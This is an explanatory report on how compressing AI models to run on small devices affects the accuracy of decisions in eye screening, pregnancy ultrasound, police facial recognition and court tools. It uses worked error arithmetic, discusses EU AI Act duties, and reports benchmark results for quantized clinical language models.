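# Reliability of AI decisions on limited edge hardware in health care, policing and the courts

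## Small devices, compressed models and decisions that cannot be undone

An edge device is a machine that runs an AI model where the data are collected, instead of sending the data to a remote server. Phones, cameras, ultrasound scanners and clinic computers can all be edge devices. Hospitals, police forces and courts use them for tasks such as screening eyes for disease, dating pregnancies, reading number plates and transcribing speech. Most of these machines have little memory, and some run on a battery or lose their connection for hours at a time.

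A model trained in a data center is often too large for a small device, so engineers compress it to make it smaller or faster. The main methods are quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits; pruning, which removes the parts that seem to matter least; and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The compressed model usually makes the same decision as the original, but in a few cases, called flips, it makes a different one. A flip can lead a clinic to send a sick patient home, which is more serious than a phone putting a photo in the wrong folder.

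Full-size models on servers also make such errors, and some of these errors cause harm because people act on an output without checking it.

### Devices in clinics, on the street and in court

Diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is a leading cause of blindness (Shahzad, Mehmood and colleagues, 2024, *Diagnostic accuracy of a smartphone-based device (VistaView) for detection of diabetic retinopathy*). A photograph of the retina can reveal it. In an offline retinal camera, the model that grades the photograph runs on the camera or an attached phone, so a nurse can get the result without a connection. Many similar-looking cameras work differently. In *Performance of a Retinal Imaging Camera With On-Device Intelligence for Primary Care*, Silvestrini, Lui and colleagues (2025) describe a camera whose built-in intelligence helps capture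 a good picture, which cloud software then accepts and routes for grading. The handheld camera in *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera*, a study in a Brazilian town of about 8,000 people, was built around a smartphone and connected to a cloud storage service. A buyer therefore has to ask whether the grading runs on the device or elsewhere.

Handheld ultrasound is a clearer case of local computing. The review *Using artificial intelligence as a technological tool in gynecologic and obstetric health* covers a 2022 system by Gomes and colleagues that uses short ultrasound videos to estimate the age of a pregnancy and whether the fetus lies in an abnormal position. Novices with minimal training can record the videos, and the system works on low-cost scanners with no internet connection. Wearables, which are smaller still, monitor vital signs continuously and flag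 anomalies, as Francy and Singh (2024) describe in *Edge AI*, using the limited power available in a wristband or patch.

Police use automatic number-plate readers. The British standards document *NASPLE v3.5* (2026) defines a "read" as the system's interpretation of a registration mark, together with the time and place. A read can therefore be wrong. The American company Flock Safety built its prototypes around off-the-shelf phones, according to Qualcomm (2020), which makes the processors. The finished camera runs Android, hibernates to save power and recharges from sunlight. In a brochure, Flock Safety describes cameras that send their images to the cloud, where software identifies the characters on the plate, so the plates are not read on the edge device itself.

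Similarly, some mobile face recognition systems send images to a remote service for matching. In December 2025 up to 50 officers in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of body cameras with face recognition, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The cameras capture people within roughly four feet of the officer and send the images to a cloud service, which compares them with 6,341 people the police have flagged, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Mobile Fortify, a phone app for US immigration agents, sends each photograph to a Customs and Border Protection matching service, according to a government document in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

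Courts have long relied on evidential breath-test instruments, which are small devices with built-in processors. They measure how much infrared light a breath sample absorbs, or how much current the alcohol generates in a fuel cell, and convert the measurement into an alcohol concentration. Most apply a fixed formula and so need no compressed model, but they raise the same questions about thresholds and about a defendant's access to the software. Speech recognition can also run on a laptop in the courtroom, which keeps a confidential recording in the building.

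Many police and court systems run entirely on servers, including searches of national photograph databases and most software that manages cases or scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. A small device's limited memory cannot cause errors in these systems, although server operators may also compress models to save money.

### Why anyone computes locally

The simplest reason to run a model on a small device is that there may be no connection. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* notes that rural clinics in poorer countries frequently lack working scanners, reliable electricity or people who can interpret the images. A model that relies on a data center also needs a fast link, which these clinics may also lack.

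Delay matters when a person acts on the output in real time. Nguyen and Hy (2026), in *Efficient Deep Learning for Medical Imaging*, put the tolerable delay for robot-assisted surgery and bedside ultrasound below a few hundred milliseconds, which a congested network cannot guarantee. A patient being screened for retinopathy can wait a minute for a grade, so delay alone is a weak argument for an offline retinal camera.

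The third reason is privacy. A scan that never leaves the clinic cannot leak in transit. Removing the name from a scan does not make it anonymous, and Nguyen and Hy cite work in which face recognition re-identified up to 83% of participants from their MRI images. Clinics do send retinal photographs to cloud services under contracts and safeguards, so Nguyen and Hy's suggestion that sending raw images to cloud servers increasingly looks incompatible with data protection law is too strong as a general rule. Local computing lowers the exposure but does not remove it, because a phone can be stolen.

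Processing data on local devices can reduce cloud fees, but it adds the cost of buying, updating and repairing many devices in many places. Cloud services typically charge for storage and for the volume of data that customers send, as Xu, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Edge Deep Learning in Computer Vision and Medical Diagnostics*. High-resolution pathology slides make that volume large.

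### How compression works

A neural network performs a long series of multiplications and additions, multiplying by numbers called weights, or parameters, that are set during training. The memory needed to store the weights depends on how many there are and how many bits each one uses. A model with 7 billion weights, a modest size for a language model, needs about 14 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. A phone with 8 GB of memory, part of which the operating system uses, cannot hold the 16-bit version, barely has room for the 8-bit version and can hold the 4-bit version.

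Image models are often far smaller. Nguyen and Hy list one with 2.1 million weights, which take up about 4 MB at 16 bits each, so on a phone it would be compressed to gain speed or save battery. On the tiny chips inside sensors, memory is again the obstacle. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers of an image model with 3.7 million weights, who did not know whether it would work on a chip with about 100 kilobytes of memory. Even at 4 bits each, the weights alone would need more than 18 times that much.

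Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse ruler. The software first finds the range of the weights, say from -1 to 1. It then divides the range into equal steps. Eight bits can label 256 values, which leaves 255 steps between them, so each step is 2/255, or about 0.008. Four bits can label 16 values, and each step is 2/15, or about 0.13. In the formula that Das and colleagues give, a weight *r* becomes the whole number

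*q* = round(*r*/*S*) + *Z*,

where *S* is the step and *Z* is the whole number that stands for zero. If *q* falls outside the available labels, the software moves it to the nearest end. To use the weight, the device turns it back into *S* × (*q* − *Z*). With 4 bits and *Z* = 8, a weight of 0.46 becomes 3 + 8 = 11, and comes back as 0.40.

A toy model shows how this can change a decision. The model multiplies three measurements from a patient by three weights, adds the results, and refers the patient to a specialist if the total is 0.5 or more.

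| Measurement | Patient's value | Original weight | Weight at 8 bits | Weight at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.460 | 0.463 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.329 | 0.267 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.133 |
| **Score** | | **0.590** | **0.591** | **0.493** |

The original model and the 8-bit version both refer this patient, but the 4-bit version does not. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, so with these measurements the score can shift by up to 0.006 at 8 bits and 0.107 at 4 bits. The decision can change only for patients whose original score was that close to the threshold.

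The example was chosen so that all three weights round down at 4 bits. Across millions of weights, many of the errors cancel, and engineers usually give each small block of weights its own step, which keeps the steps short. But a real network has many layers, and an error in an early layer feeds into all the later ones. Running the device again on the same photograph will normally produce the same wrong answer, because the stored weights do not change.

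Engineers can quantize a model after training, which is quick, or simulate the rounding during further training so that the weights adjust to it. Das and colleagues call the first approach post-training quantization and the second quantization-aware training.

Many of a network's weights contribute little, and pruning removes them. The software scores each weight's importance, often by size alone, sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and briefly retrains the rest to recover lost accuracy. Engineers may repeat the cycle several times. Francy and Singh give the example of a network with three inputs, two intermediate units and one output, which has eight connections. Weight pruning deletes single connections, while neuron pruning deletes a whole unit and all its connections. Deleting one intermediate unit removes the three connections into it and the one out of it, half the total. This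 makes the network smaller on any hardware, whereas the scattered zeros left by weight pruning save little time unless the device can skip them.

The software measures a connection's importance as an average over the available data, so a connection that matters only for a rare disease may score close to zero.

Distillation trains a second, smaller model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Engineers run the teacher on many examples and record its full output for each. For one retinal photograph, that might be 70% moderate disease, 25% mild and 5% none. They then train the student to reproduce those three numbers, and often the correct label as well. The numbers carry more information than the label alone because they indicate that this eye looks somewhat like a mild case and hardly like a healthy one. Only the student goes onto the device. Nguyen and Hy warn that the student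 inherits the teacher's systematic biases along with its skill.

Developers can combine these methods, and they often apply quantization last. Each method reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on the task and the device, from almost nothing to a great deal.

### Counting the errors

A system that flags people can miss someone it should have flagged or flag someone it should not have. How often it makes each error depends on its threshold, the score at which it raises an alert. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a lower threshold finds more wanted people but also wrongly flags more passers-by. The guide reports that the National Physical Laboratory, an independent institute, tested the algorithm that two British forces use on live video of crowds. At the forces' settings, the algorithm recognized 89% of the people on a watchlist. With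 10,000 images on the list, it wrongly flagged at most 1 in 6,000 of the other people.

Applied to an imaginary crowd of 60,100 people, 100 of them on the list, those rates give the following counts.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 89 | 10 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 59,990 | 60,001 |
| Total | 100 | 60,000 | 60,100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 89 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of people not on the list whom the system flags, here 10 of 60,000. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, here 89 of 99, or 90%. This last figure matters most to an officer looking at an alert, and it depends on the crowd as much as on the algorithm. If only 10 people on the list had walked past, the system would have produced about 9 correct alerts and the same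 10 false ones, and the positive predictive value would have fallen to 47%. The same arithmetic applies to a screening test for a rare disease.

Overall accuracy hides all this. A system that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.8% of this crowd.

The table also shows why comparing totals is not enough to evaluate a compressed model. Compression cannot change who is on the list, so when it flips a decision, the person moves up or down within a column. If three wanted people drop out of the top row and three other wanted people enter it, sensitivity stays at 89%, but the system now misses three people it caught before compression.

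Calibration, the fourth measure, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model labels 100 retinal photographs as diseased, each with 90% confidence, and about 90 of the eyes are diseased, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are, it is overconfident. Calibration matters most when a clinic uses the confidence to decide which cases a doctor should see. A face recognition system's similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

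### More to ask of less hardware

AI has to make fewer errors in medicine, policing and the courts than in most other uses, and people need reasons for its decisions. A doctor wants to know what in the image suggested disease, and a defendant wants to know why the software picked out his face. *A Survey on Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) notes that simplifying a model to fit a small device can lower its accuracy and even add to legal liability, and that any explanation has to run within the same computing limits. One common way to explain a decision is to cover up the image patch by patch and record how the output changes. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, that takes 196 extra runs of the model, so a device that takes a twentieth of a second to make a diagnosis takes about ten seconds to explain it.

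How much a small model's lower accuracy matters depends on the alternative. If a rural clinic has no ultrasound service, the model should be compared with no scan at all, and a somewhat less accurate one may still save lives. Police officers seldom face that choice, because an officer with a doubtful match on a phone can usually ask more questions or send the image to a trained examiner. A police force needs a better reason than convenience to accept a weaker model for the sake of speed.

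### What makes a harm permanent

A harm is permanent when correcting the error later does not restore what the person lost. Death is the clearest example. Missing a treatment can be nearly as irreversible, because many treatments work only within a certain period. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system*, the protocol for a study in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, gives the example of low-dose aspirin, which women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, should start before 20 weeks. If a device dates a pregnancy at 17 weeks when it is 21, the woman and her midwife believe they still have time to start aspirin, but the 20-week limit has passed. Missed treatment for retinopathy can also cause permanent harm, because treatment mostly protects the sight that is left.

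Whether a false alarm or a miss does more lasting damage depends on the domain. In eye screening, a false alarm leads to a specialist, who re-examines the eye and finds nothing wrong, but after a miss the patient may not be examined again for a year or more. In face matching, a false alarm is more dangerous for the person on camera, because an arrest may follow within minutes. The campaign group EFF warns of long fights to prove innocence and of imprisonment for crimes the person never committed. A court can release someone after four months in jail and a government can pay compensation, but the person cannot get those months back and has often lost a job or a home as well.

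Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm. In their *Joint Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) and Information Security Impact Assessment* (2024), South Wales Police and Gwent Police argue for a face recognition app on officers' phones partly because some people in a medical or mental health crisis cannot give their names, and a delay in identifying them could be fatal. This argument supports using the app in an emergency, but offers little support for using it when the person is safe and the only question is whether to arrest them.

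A criminal record lasts because it is copied. Even after a court dismisses a charge, the arrest may remain in police files and in the databases of companies that sell background checks, where an employer can find it years later. The record can also affect later police searches. The app in Wales compares a photograph with custody images, and the two forces say their database holds a separate image from each previous detention. Unless the police delete the photograph from a mistaken arrest, the software can still return it as a match.

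## Deciding what the device may be allowed to decide

Before choosing hardware, a hospital or police force should decide how accurate the system has to be. If it buys the device first, whatever accuracy the device achieves tends to become the standard. A usable requirement specifies the decision, the people it affects, the places where the device will work, the highest tolerable rates of misses and false alarms, and what staff will do when the device fails.

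### Sorting decisions by what an error would do

The buyer needs to know how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon anyone would notice. A court that keeps the recording of a hearing can correct a transcription error in minutes, but if nobody replays the recording until an appeal two years later, the defendant may have spent those years in prison.

Canada's government sorts its own automated decisions in a similar way. A 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* put brief, reversible effects at the bottom of a four-level scale and "irreversible and perpetual" ones at the top. The Government of Canada's current version also takes account of the context and the risks in the data. The level determines which safeguards a department must adopt.

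The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, treats reversibility more coarsely. Under Article 7, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the European Commission considers reversibility when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list, but it cannot treat any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. That makes sense for a law that has to catch every serious use, but a buyer needs finer distinctions, because this rule would put almost everything a hospital or police force does into one class.

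A device can have one of three roles. It can act alone, so that its output takes effect without anyone checking it. It can advise a person who makes the decision. Or it can sort cases for a person, who still looks at all of them but in a different order. The table suggests a role for some common decisions.

| Decision | Result of an error | Reversible? | Who would notice, and when | Role of the device |
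|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a nurse to retake a blurred retinal photograph | A lost minute | Yes | The nurse, at once | Act alone |
| Refer a patient to an eye specialist | An unnecessary trip | Mostly | The specialist, at the appointment | Act alone |
| Tell a patient to come back in a year | Untreated disease | Often not | Perhaps nobody, until sight fails | Act alone only if trials show very few misses |
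| Reorder a radiologist's queue of scans | A delay | Depends on the illness | The radiologist, on reaching the scan | Sort |
| Draft the transcript of a hearing | A misquoted witness | Yes, while the recording exists | Anyone who replays it | Advise |
| Alert an officer to a face in a crowd | A short stop | Mostly | The officer, within minutes | Advise |
| Arrest someone or keep them in jail | Lost liberty, work or housing | No | A lawyer, after days or months | None, beyond prompting an inquiry |

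The second and third rows describe the same retinal camera. A specialist sees the patients it wrongly refers but not the ones it wrongly clears, so the clinic might let it refer patients on its own but have a person check some of those it clears. Sorting is usually the safest role, but a stroke patient whose scan drops to the bottom of the queue can lose brain tissue while waiting, so even a device that only sorts needs a limit on how long it may delay a case.

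### Rare targets and false alerts

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system has a sensitivity of 89% and gives one false alert for every 6,000 people who are not on the list, it will produce about 9 correct alerts and 17 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 35%. At the same rates, the positive predictive value was 90% for the crowd in the previous section, because 100 people in it were on the watchlist.

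Suppose, for illustration, that a weaker device has a sensitivity of 85% and gives one false alert per 3,000 people. It would produce 8 or 9 correct alerts and 33 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall from 35% to 20%. Nearly all of the fall comes from the extra false alerts. The lower sensitivity alone would reduce the value to 34%, while doubling the false alerts alone would reduce it to 21%.

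In general,

positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of the crowd on the list, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false positive rate. With the first system, half the alerts are correct when about 1 person in 5,300 is on the list, or 19 people in this crowd. Below that, most alerts are wrong.

The first system's figures come from the National Physical Laboratory's test, described in the previous section, of the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. According to *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), about 400 recruits walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, roughly ten times each. The laboratory replayed the video against 178,000 police photographs of other people, and in about 4,000 passes the software gave 12 false alerts, a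 rate of 0.30%. Real watchlists are much shorter and offer fewer chances of a false match, so Mansfield divided the rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. The result is 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000 passes.

This estimate is based on 12 alerts, which were set off by only seven people. Even if the 12 were independent, chance alone would make any rate from about 1 in 3,400 to 1 in 11,500 plausible. The weaker device's rate of 1 in 3,000 is only just outside that range.

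The threshold makes a large difference. The next table applies Mansfield's results for a 10,000-image list to the crowd of 100,000.

| | Sensitivity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.62 | 82% | 8.2 | up to 4 | at least 67% |
| Threshold 0.60 | 89% | 8.9 | 17 | 35% |
| Threshold 0.56 | 94% | 9.4 | 65 | 13% |
| Weaker device (illustrative) | 85% | 8.5 | 33 | 20% |

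Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 finds one more wanted person in every two such crowds but adds about 48 false alerts per crowd.

The same test shows how a shortage of computing power can cost accuracy, even on a server. The software has to find the faces in each video frame before it can compare them with the list. At the 0.60 threshold, strict settings for finding faces gave a sensitivity of 85%. Looser settings raised it to 89% but gave the computer more faces to process, and the laboratory could loosen them only as far as the servers could keep up with live video. A processor inside a camera would probably reach that limit sooner. The strict settings also produced slightly fewer false alerts, 10 instead of 12, so in this test the lack of computing power led to missed people and not to wrongful stops. (The rows for 0.62 and 0.56 use the strict settings.)

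British police guidance from the College of Policing suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In the crowd of 100,000, a system at that limit would give 100 false alerts for every 9 correct ones, so a police force could follow the guidance while 11 out of 12 alerts were wrong. A requirement should also set a minimum positive predictive value for the crowds the force expects, or a maximum number of false alerts per day.

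An average can also hide a higher error rate for one group. The 2026 evaluation replayed the 2022 video through software from another company, Corsight. With a threshold of 50 on Corsight's scale and an 18,000-image watchlist, the estimated false positive rate was comfortably within the guidance overall, at 1 in 1,900, but for Black women it was about 1 in 375, far too high to meet it. This estimate is rough, because only 10 people set off false alerts at that threshold, but Mansfield found a similar pattern in the NEC software. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people with false matches were Black, although Black recruits made 29% of the passes.

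Both evaluations found no statistically significant difference in false alerts at the higher thresholds that police use. At Corsight's threshold of 55, only three people had a false alert, far too few to show whether the groups differ. A police force should set the ceiling for each group separately and test enough people to find out whether the system meets it.

### From a test to a street

Software can do much worse at one site than at another. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognized 89% of the wanted people in the 2022 video. Before that test, in the first half of 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had tried the software in Chelmsford, Essex, where 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the same threshold, it identified only 50.7% of the people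 on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False identifications were extremely rare. The system was better at recognizing men and Black participants than women and people from other ethnic groups.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that site conditions affected identification in both studies. A requirement of "89% sensitivity" therefore means little unless it also specifies the camera, lighting and crowd density. In Mansfield's test, sensitivity fell from 91% to 85% when more than 70 people a minute walked toward the camera. The system identified shorter people least reliably on the most crowded day, probably because taller people blocked the camera's view of them.

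Essex Police stopped using the system while it studied the results, then kept the threshold at 55. Its scientific adviser had considered 51, which would have identified another 1.7% of wanted people but raised the false alarm rate by 0.23 percentage points. The false alarm figure appears to be for a list of 180,000 images. With a list of 18,000, lowering the threshold to 51 would produce about 23 more false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. If each such crowd contained 10 wanted people, the police would find one more of them in every six crowds. Keeping the threshold at 55 seems right for routine street policing, but the police might reasonably accept 51 when searching for a kidnapped child.

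Results from live use look much better than the example. In the year to September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded 10 false alerts, according to its report *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). A false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 would have produced about 500. A stricter threshold may explain much of the gap, since Mansfield recorded no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64, even against 178,000 images. Wanted people were also more common than in the example, with about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned.

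Officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged by facial recognition, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. None was arrested. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten were Black, though the police called the sample very small. Errors by a system that only advises should have consequences this limited, because an officer can look at the alert, ask a few questions and let the person go. The same ten errors would have been far more serious if an alert had been enough for an arrest.

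However, live counts cannot replace a test. They include a false alert only if officers discover the mistake, and they cannot measure sensitivity because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. Essex Police's system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match after it returned to use in April 2026, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is good evidence of a low false positive rate, but it does not show whether the system still misses half the people on the list.

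### On the device, on a server, or both

Once the requirement is clear, the buyer can compare designs. A device that recognizes faces offline has to store the watchlist, or at least numerical descriptions of the faces on it. Someone who steals the device may get the list, and a device that has been offline since yesterday may raise an alert for a person the police have since cleared.

A server can run a larger model and always use the latest list, but the device cannot use it when the connection fails. Xu and colleagues treat the edge as a complement to the cloud. In a two-stage design, a small model on the device screens cases first and sends only the likely ones to a larger model on the server.

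Suppose the small model uses a low threshold, so that it flags 95% of the wanted people and 1 in 100 of everyone else. It sends about 1,000 faces from the crowd of 100,000 to the larger model, and the other 99% of the images never leave the device. The larger model then recognizes 94% of the wanted people whose faces it receives and wrongly accepts 1 in 60 of the others. The combined sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.94, or 89%, and the combined false positive rate is 1 in 6,000. These rates match those of the server system in the example, with a hundredth of the traffic.

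The server cannot recover anyone the device failed to send, so the first model has to miss very few people. The second model's task is also harder than its ordinary test results suggest, because it receives only faces that the first model matched or nearly matched to a wanted person, and the two models will often find the same faces similar. The buyer should therefore test both stages together.

A two-stage system needs a rule for when the connection drops. In eye screening, the clinic can store the photograph and tell the patient that the result will come later. On the street, the safe rule is for the device to raise no alert, because the small model's low threshold would give about 1,000 false alerts in this crowd if the model decided alone.

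### Screening eyes where specialists are scarce

Diabetic retinopathy screening shows why clinics want an offline device and which problems such a device would not solve. Google researchers studied an early screening system in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019 (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). Thailand then had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and uploaded the pictures to a server for grading.

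Slow connections held up the queue, and at one clinic a two-hour outage halved the number of patients nurses could screen that day. The system also rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images for poor quality, often because nurses had taken them in rooms they could not darken. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy.

Moving the model onto the camera would have dealt with the slow connections, but the rooms would still have been too bright. A camera that checks image quality on the spot can at least prompt staff to retake a photograph while the patient is still in the chair.

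Trials of offline screening have had good results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening With an Offline Artificial Intelligence System on a Smartphone* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared a phone-based camera's grades with those of ophthalmologists for 213 patients at public dispensaries in Mumbai. The device detected all 15 patients whose disease was serious enough for a referral, a sensitivity of 100%. It wrongly flagged 23 of the other 198, so its specificity (the share of patients not needing a referral whom it correctly cleared) was 88%. With only 15 true cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 78% to 100%, so the trial could not rule out that the device misses one serious case in five.

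A larger trial of the same company's software gave a firmer estimate. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy (SMART) study* (Sosale, Aravind and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 900 adults and found a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92.5% for disease that needed a referral. The trial took place at a specialist diabetes center, where staff may take better photographs than staff at a busy village clinic can.

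Many patients cannot see a specialist, which makes these error rates easier to defend. Suppose 1,000 people have diabetes, 70 of them need a referral (about the same share as in Mumbai), and a visiting specialist has time to examine 150. If she chooses the 150 at random, she will find 10 or 11 of the 70. If the device screens everyone first, with the accuracy measured in the larger trial, it will flag 65 of the 70 and about 70 people who don't need a referral. The specialist can examine all 135 and will find about six times as many patients who need a referral, even though the device makes about 75 mistakes.

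The advantage depends on how many photographs are usable. If a fifth of the patients have unusable ones and the clinic refers them all, the specialist receives about 308 people, twice as many as she can see. The clinic then has to choose patients some other way again, and a device with excellent published accuracy helps much less than promised. A buyer should therefore set a maximum share of unusable photographs and ask whether a trial's results include those patients.

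Finding disease also does not help a patient who cannot get or afford treatment. The five people whom the device misses may be worse off than if they had not been screened, because someone with blurring sight may not seek help after a negative result. Clinics can reduce this harm by telling all patients to return if their sight changes, whatever the result. The argument for using the device also holds only while the shortage lasts. Once a town has enough specialists or a reliable connection to a better model, the offline device has to be judged against those alternatives, and a health ministry should not use its presence as a reason to stop training doctors.

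### Duties and dates under the EU AI Act

The AI Act makes part of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk because Annex III lists its use as sensitive, or because it is part of the safety of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Most software that screens for disease qualifies in the second way, as a medical device. Annex III covers several police uses, including remote biometric identification and tools that assess the reliability of evidence. It also covers systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law, but generally not purely clerical court software.

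Live face recognition faces a further restriction, because the European Commission's *AI Act* includes real-time biometric identification by police in public places among nine banned practices. The ban has exceptions, such as searches for missing people and for suspects in certain serious crimes, which usually need prior authorization from a court or an independent authority. The Act does not govern deployments by the British police forces above, which are outside the EU.

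Article 9 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means that the system copes with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. The supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum percentage, because a figure that suits a retinal camera would not suit a transcription tool. These duties apply to the system the customer receives, so a supplier of an edge device should report the accuracy of the compressed model, not the original.

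Users also have duties. A public authority must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses a high-risk system, as the commentary *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. For most biometric matches, it requires two people to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

Most of these duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The requirements for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Medical devices are still in the second group, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026), but AI in machinery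 has moved to separate rules.

Systems already in use get more time. If a supplier puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. When public authorities are the intended users, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that installs cameras in 2027 could therefore run them for about three years before the high-risk duties apply. Replacing the original model with a heavily compressed one might count as a significant change, because it can alter the accuracy the force relied on.

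The EU delayed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing since updated. The rest are still in preparation, so suppliers have no official standard for showing that a system is accurate or robust enough.

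Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the problem, and that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive. The duties on risk and accuracy do not seem excessive for a device that can cause someone to lose their sight or liberty, since a careful buyer would want the same information even if no law required it. A hospital or police force that buys before the new dates can write these duties into the contract, with its own figures for misses, false alarms and unusable images.

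## Choosing how to compress the model

Once the buyer has set limits on errors, the supplier has to make the model fit the device without exceeding them. Quantization, pruning and distillation can save similar amounts of memory, but they tend to harm different people. In recent studies, quantization to 8 bits changed little. Pruning worsened results most for speakers whose speech the model already recognized worst, while distillation usually made the model somewhat worse for everyone. The effects of 4-bit quantization varied so much that results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

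### Clinical language models at 8 and 4 bits

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five language models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the size they treat as the practical limit for a clinic server with one graphics card. Two were general models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), and three had extra training on medical text (BioMistral, Meditron and Med42). They ran each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Their quantization method, GPTQ, is applied after training and uses a few sample texts to limit the rounding error.

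The study used five tests. MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the 1,000 questions from MedMCQA come from Indian medical entrance exams. Med-HALT contains 1,000 answers, half of them false, and the model has to identify the false ones. The study also used 150 open-ended medical conversations from HealthBench, with marking criteria written by physicians, but only for the three models that can hold a conversation. MedSafetyBench contains 450 requests that violate medical ethics, which the model should refuse.

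The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

| Model and test | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Relative change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MedQA | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.1 | −0.4% |
| Llama, MedMCQA | 17.8 | 17.6 | 15.8 | −11.2% |
| Llama, HealthBench | 49.4 | 47.7 | 38.0 | −23.0% |
| Llama, HealthBench emergencies | 47.1 | 45.6 | 45.8 | −2.6% |
| Qwen, MedMCQA | 29.7 | 29.9 | 29.2 | −1.7% |
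| Qwen, HealthBench | 23.6 | 23.0 | 22.9 | −3.0% |
| Qwen, HealthBench emergencies | 28.9 | 26.2 | 21.2 | −26.8% |
| BioMistral, MedMCQA | 21.3 | 20.9 | 17.1 | −19.7% |
| Med42, MedQA | 61.0 | 61.2 | 56.9 | −6.8% |
| Med42, HealthBench | 30.0 | 30.3 | 32.8 | +9.3% |

At 8 bits, no score on the two exams or Med-HALT fell by more than 1.9% of its original value, but Qwen's score on emergencies fell by 9.4%. Twagirayezu and Mitra therefore go too far in calling 8 bits safe for every model and test.

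The largest losses at 4 bits are less reliable than they look. BioMistral's score fell by 19.7% in relative terms, which is 42 fewer correct answers out of 1,000 questions. Before compression, BioMistral and Llama both scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something other than a lack of medical knowledge must have lowered their scores, perhaps the way the test software read the answers.

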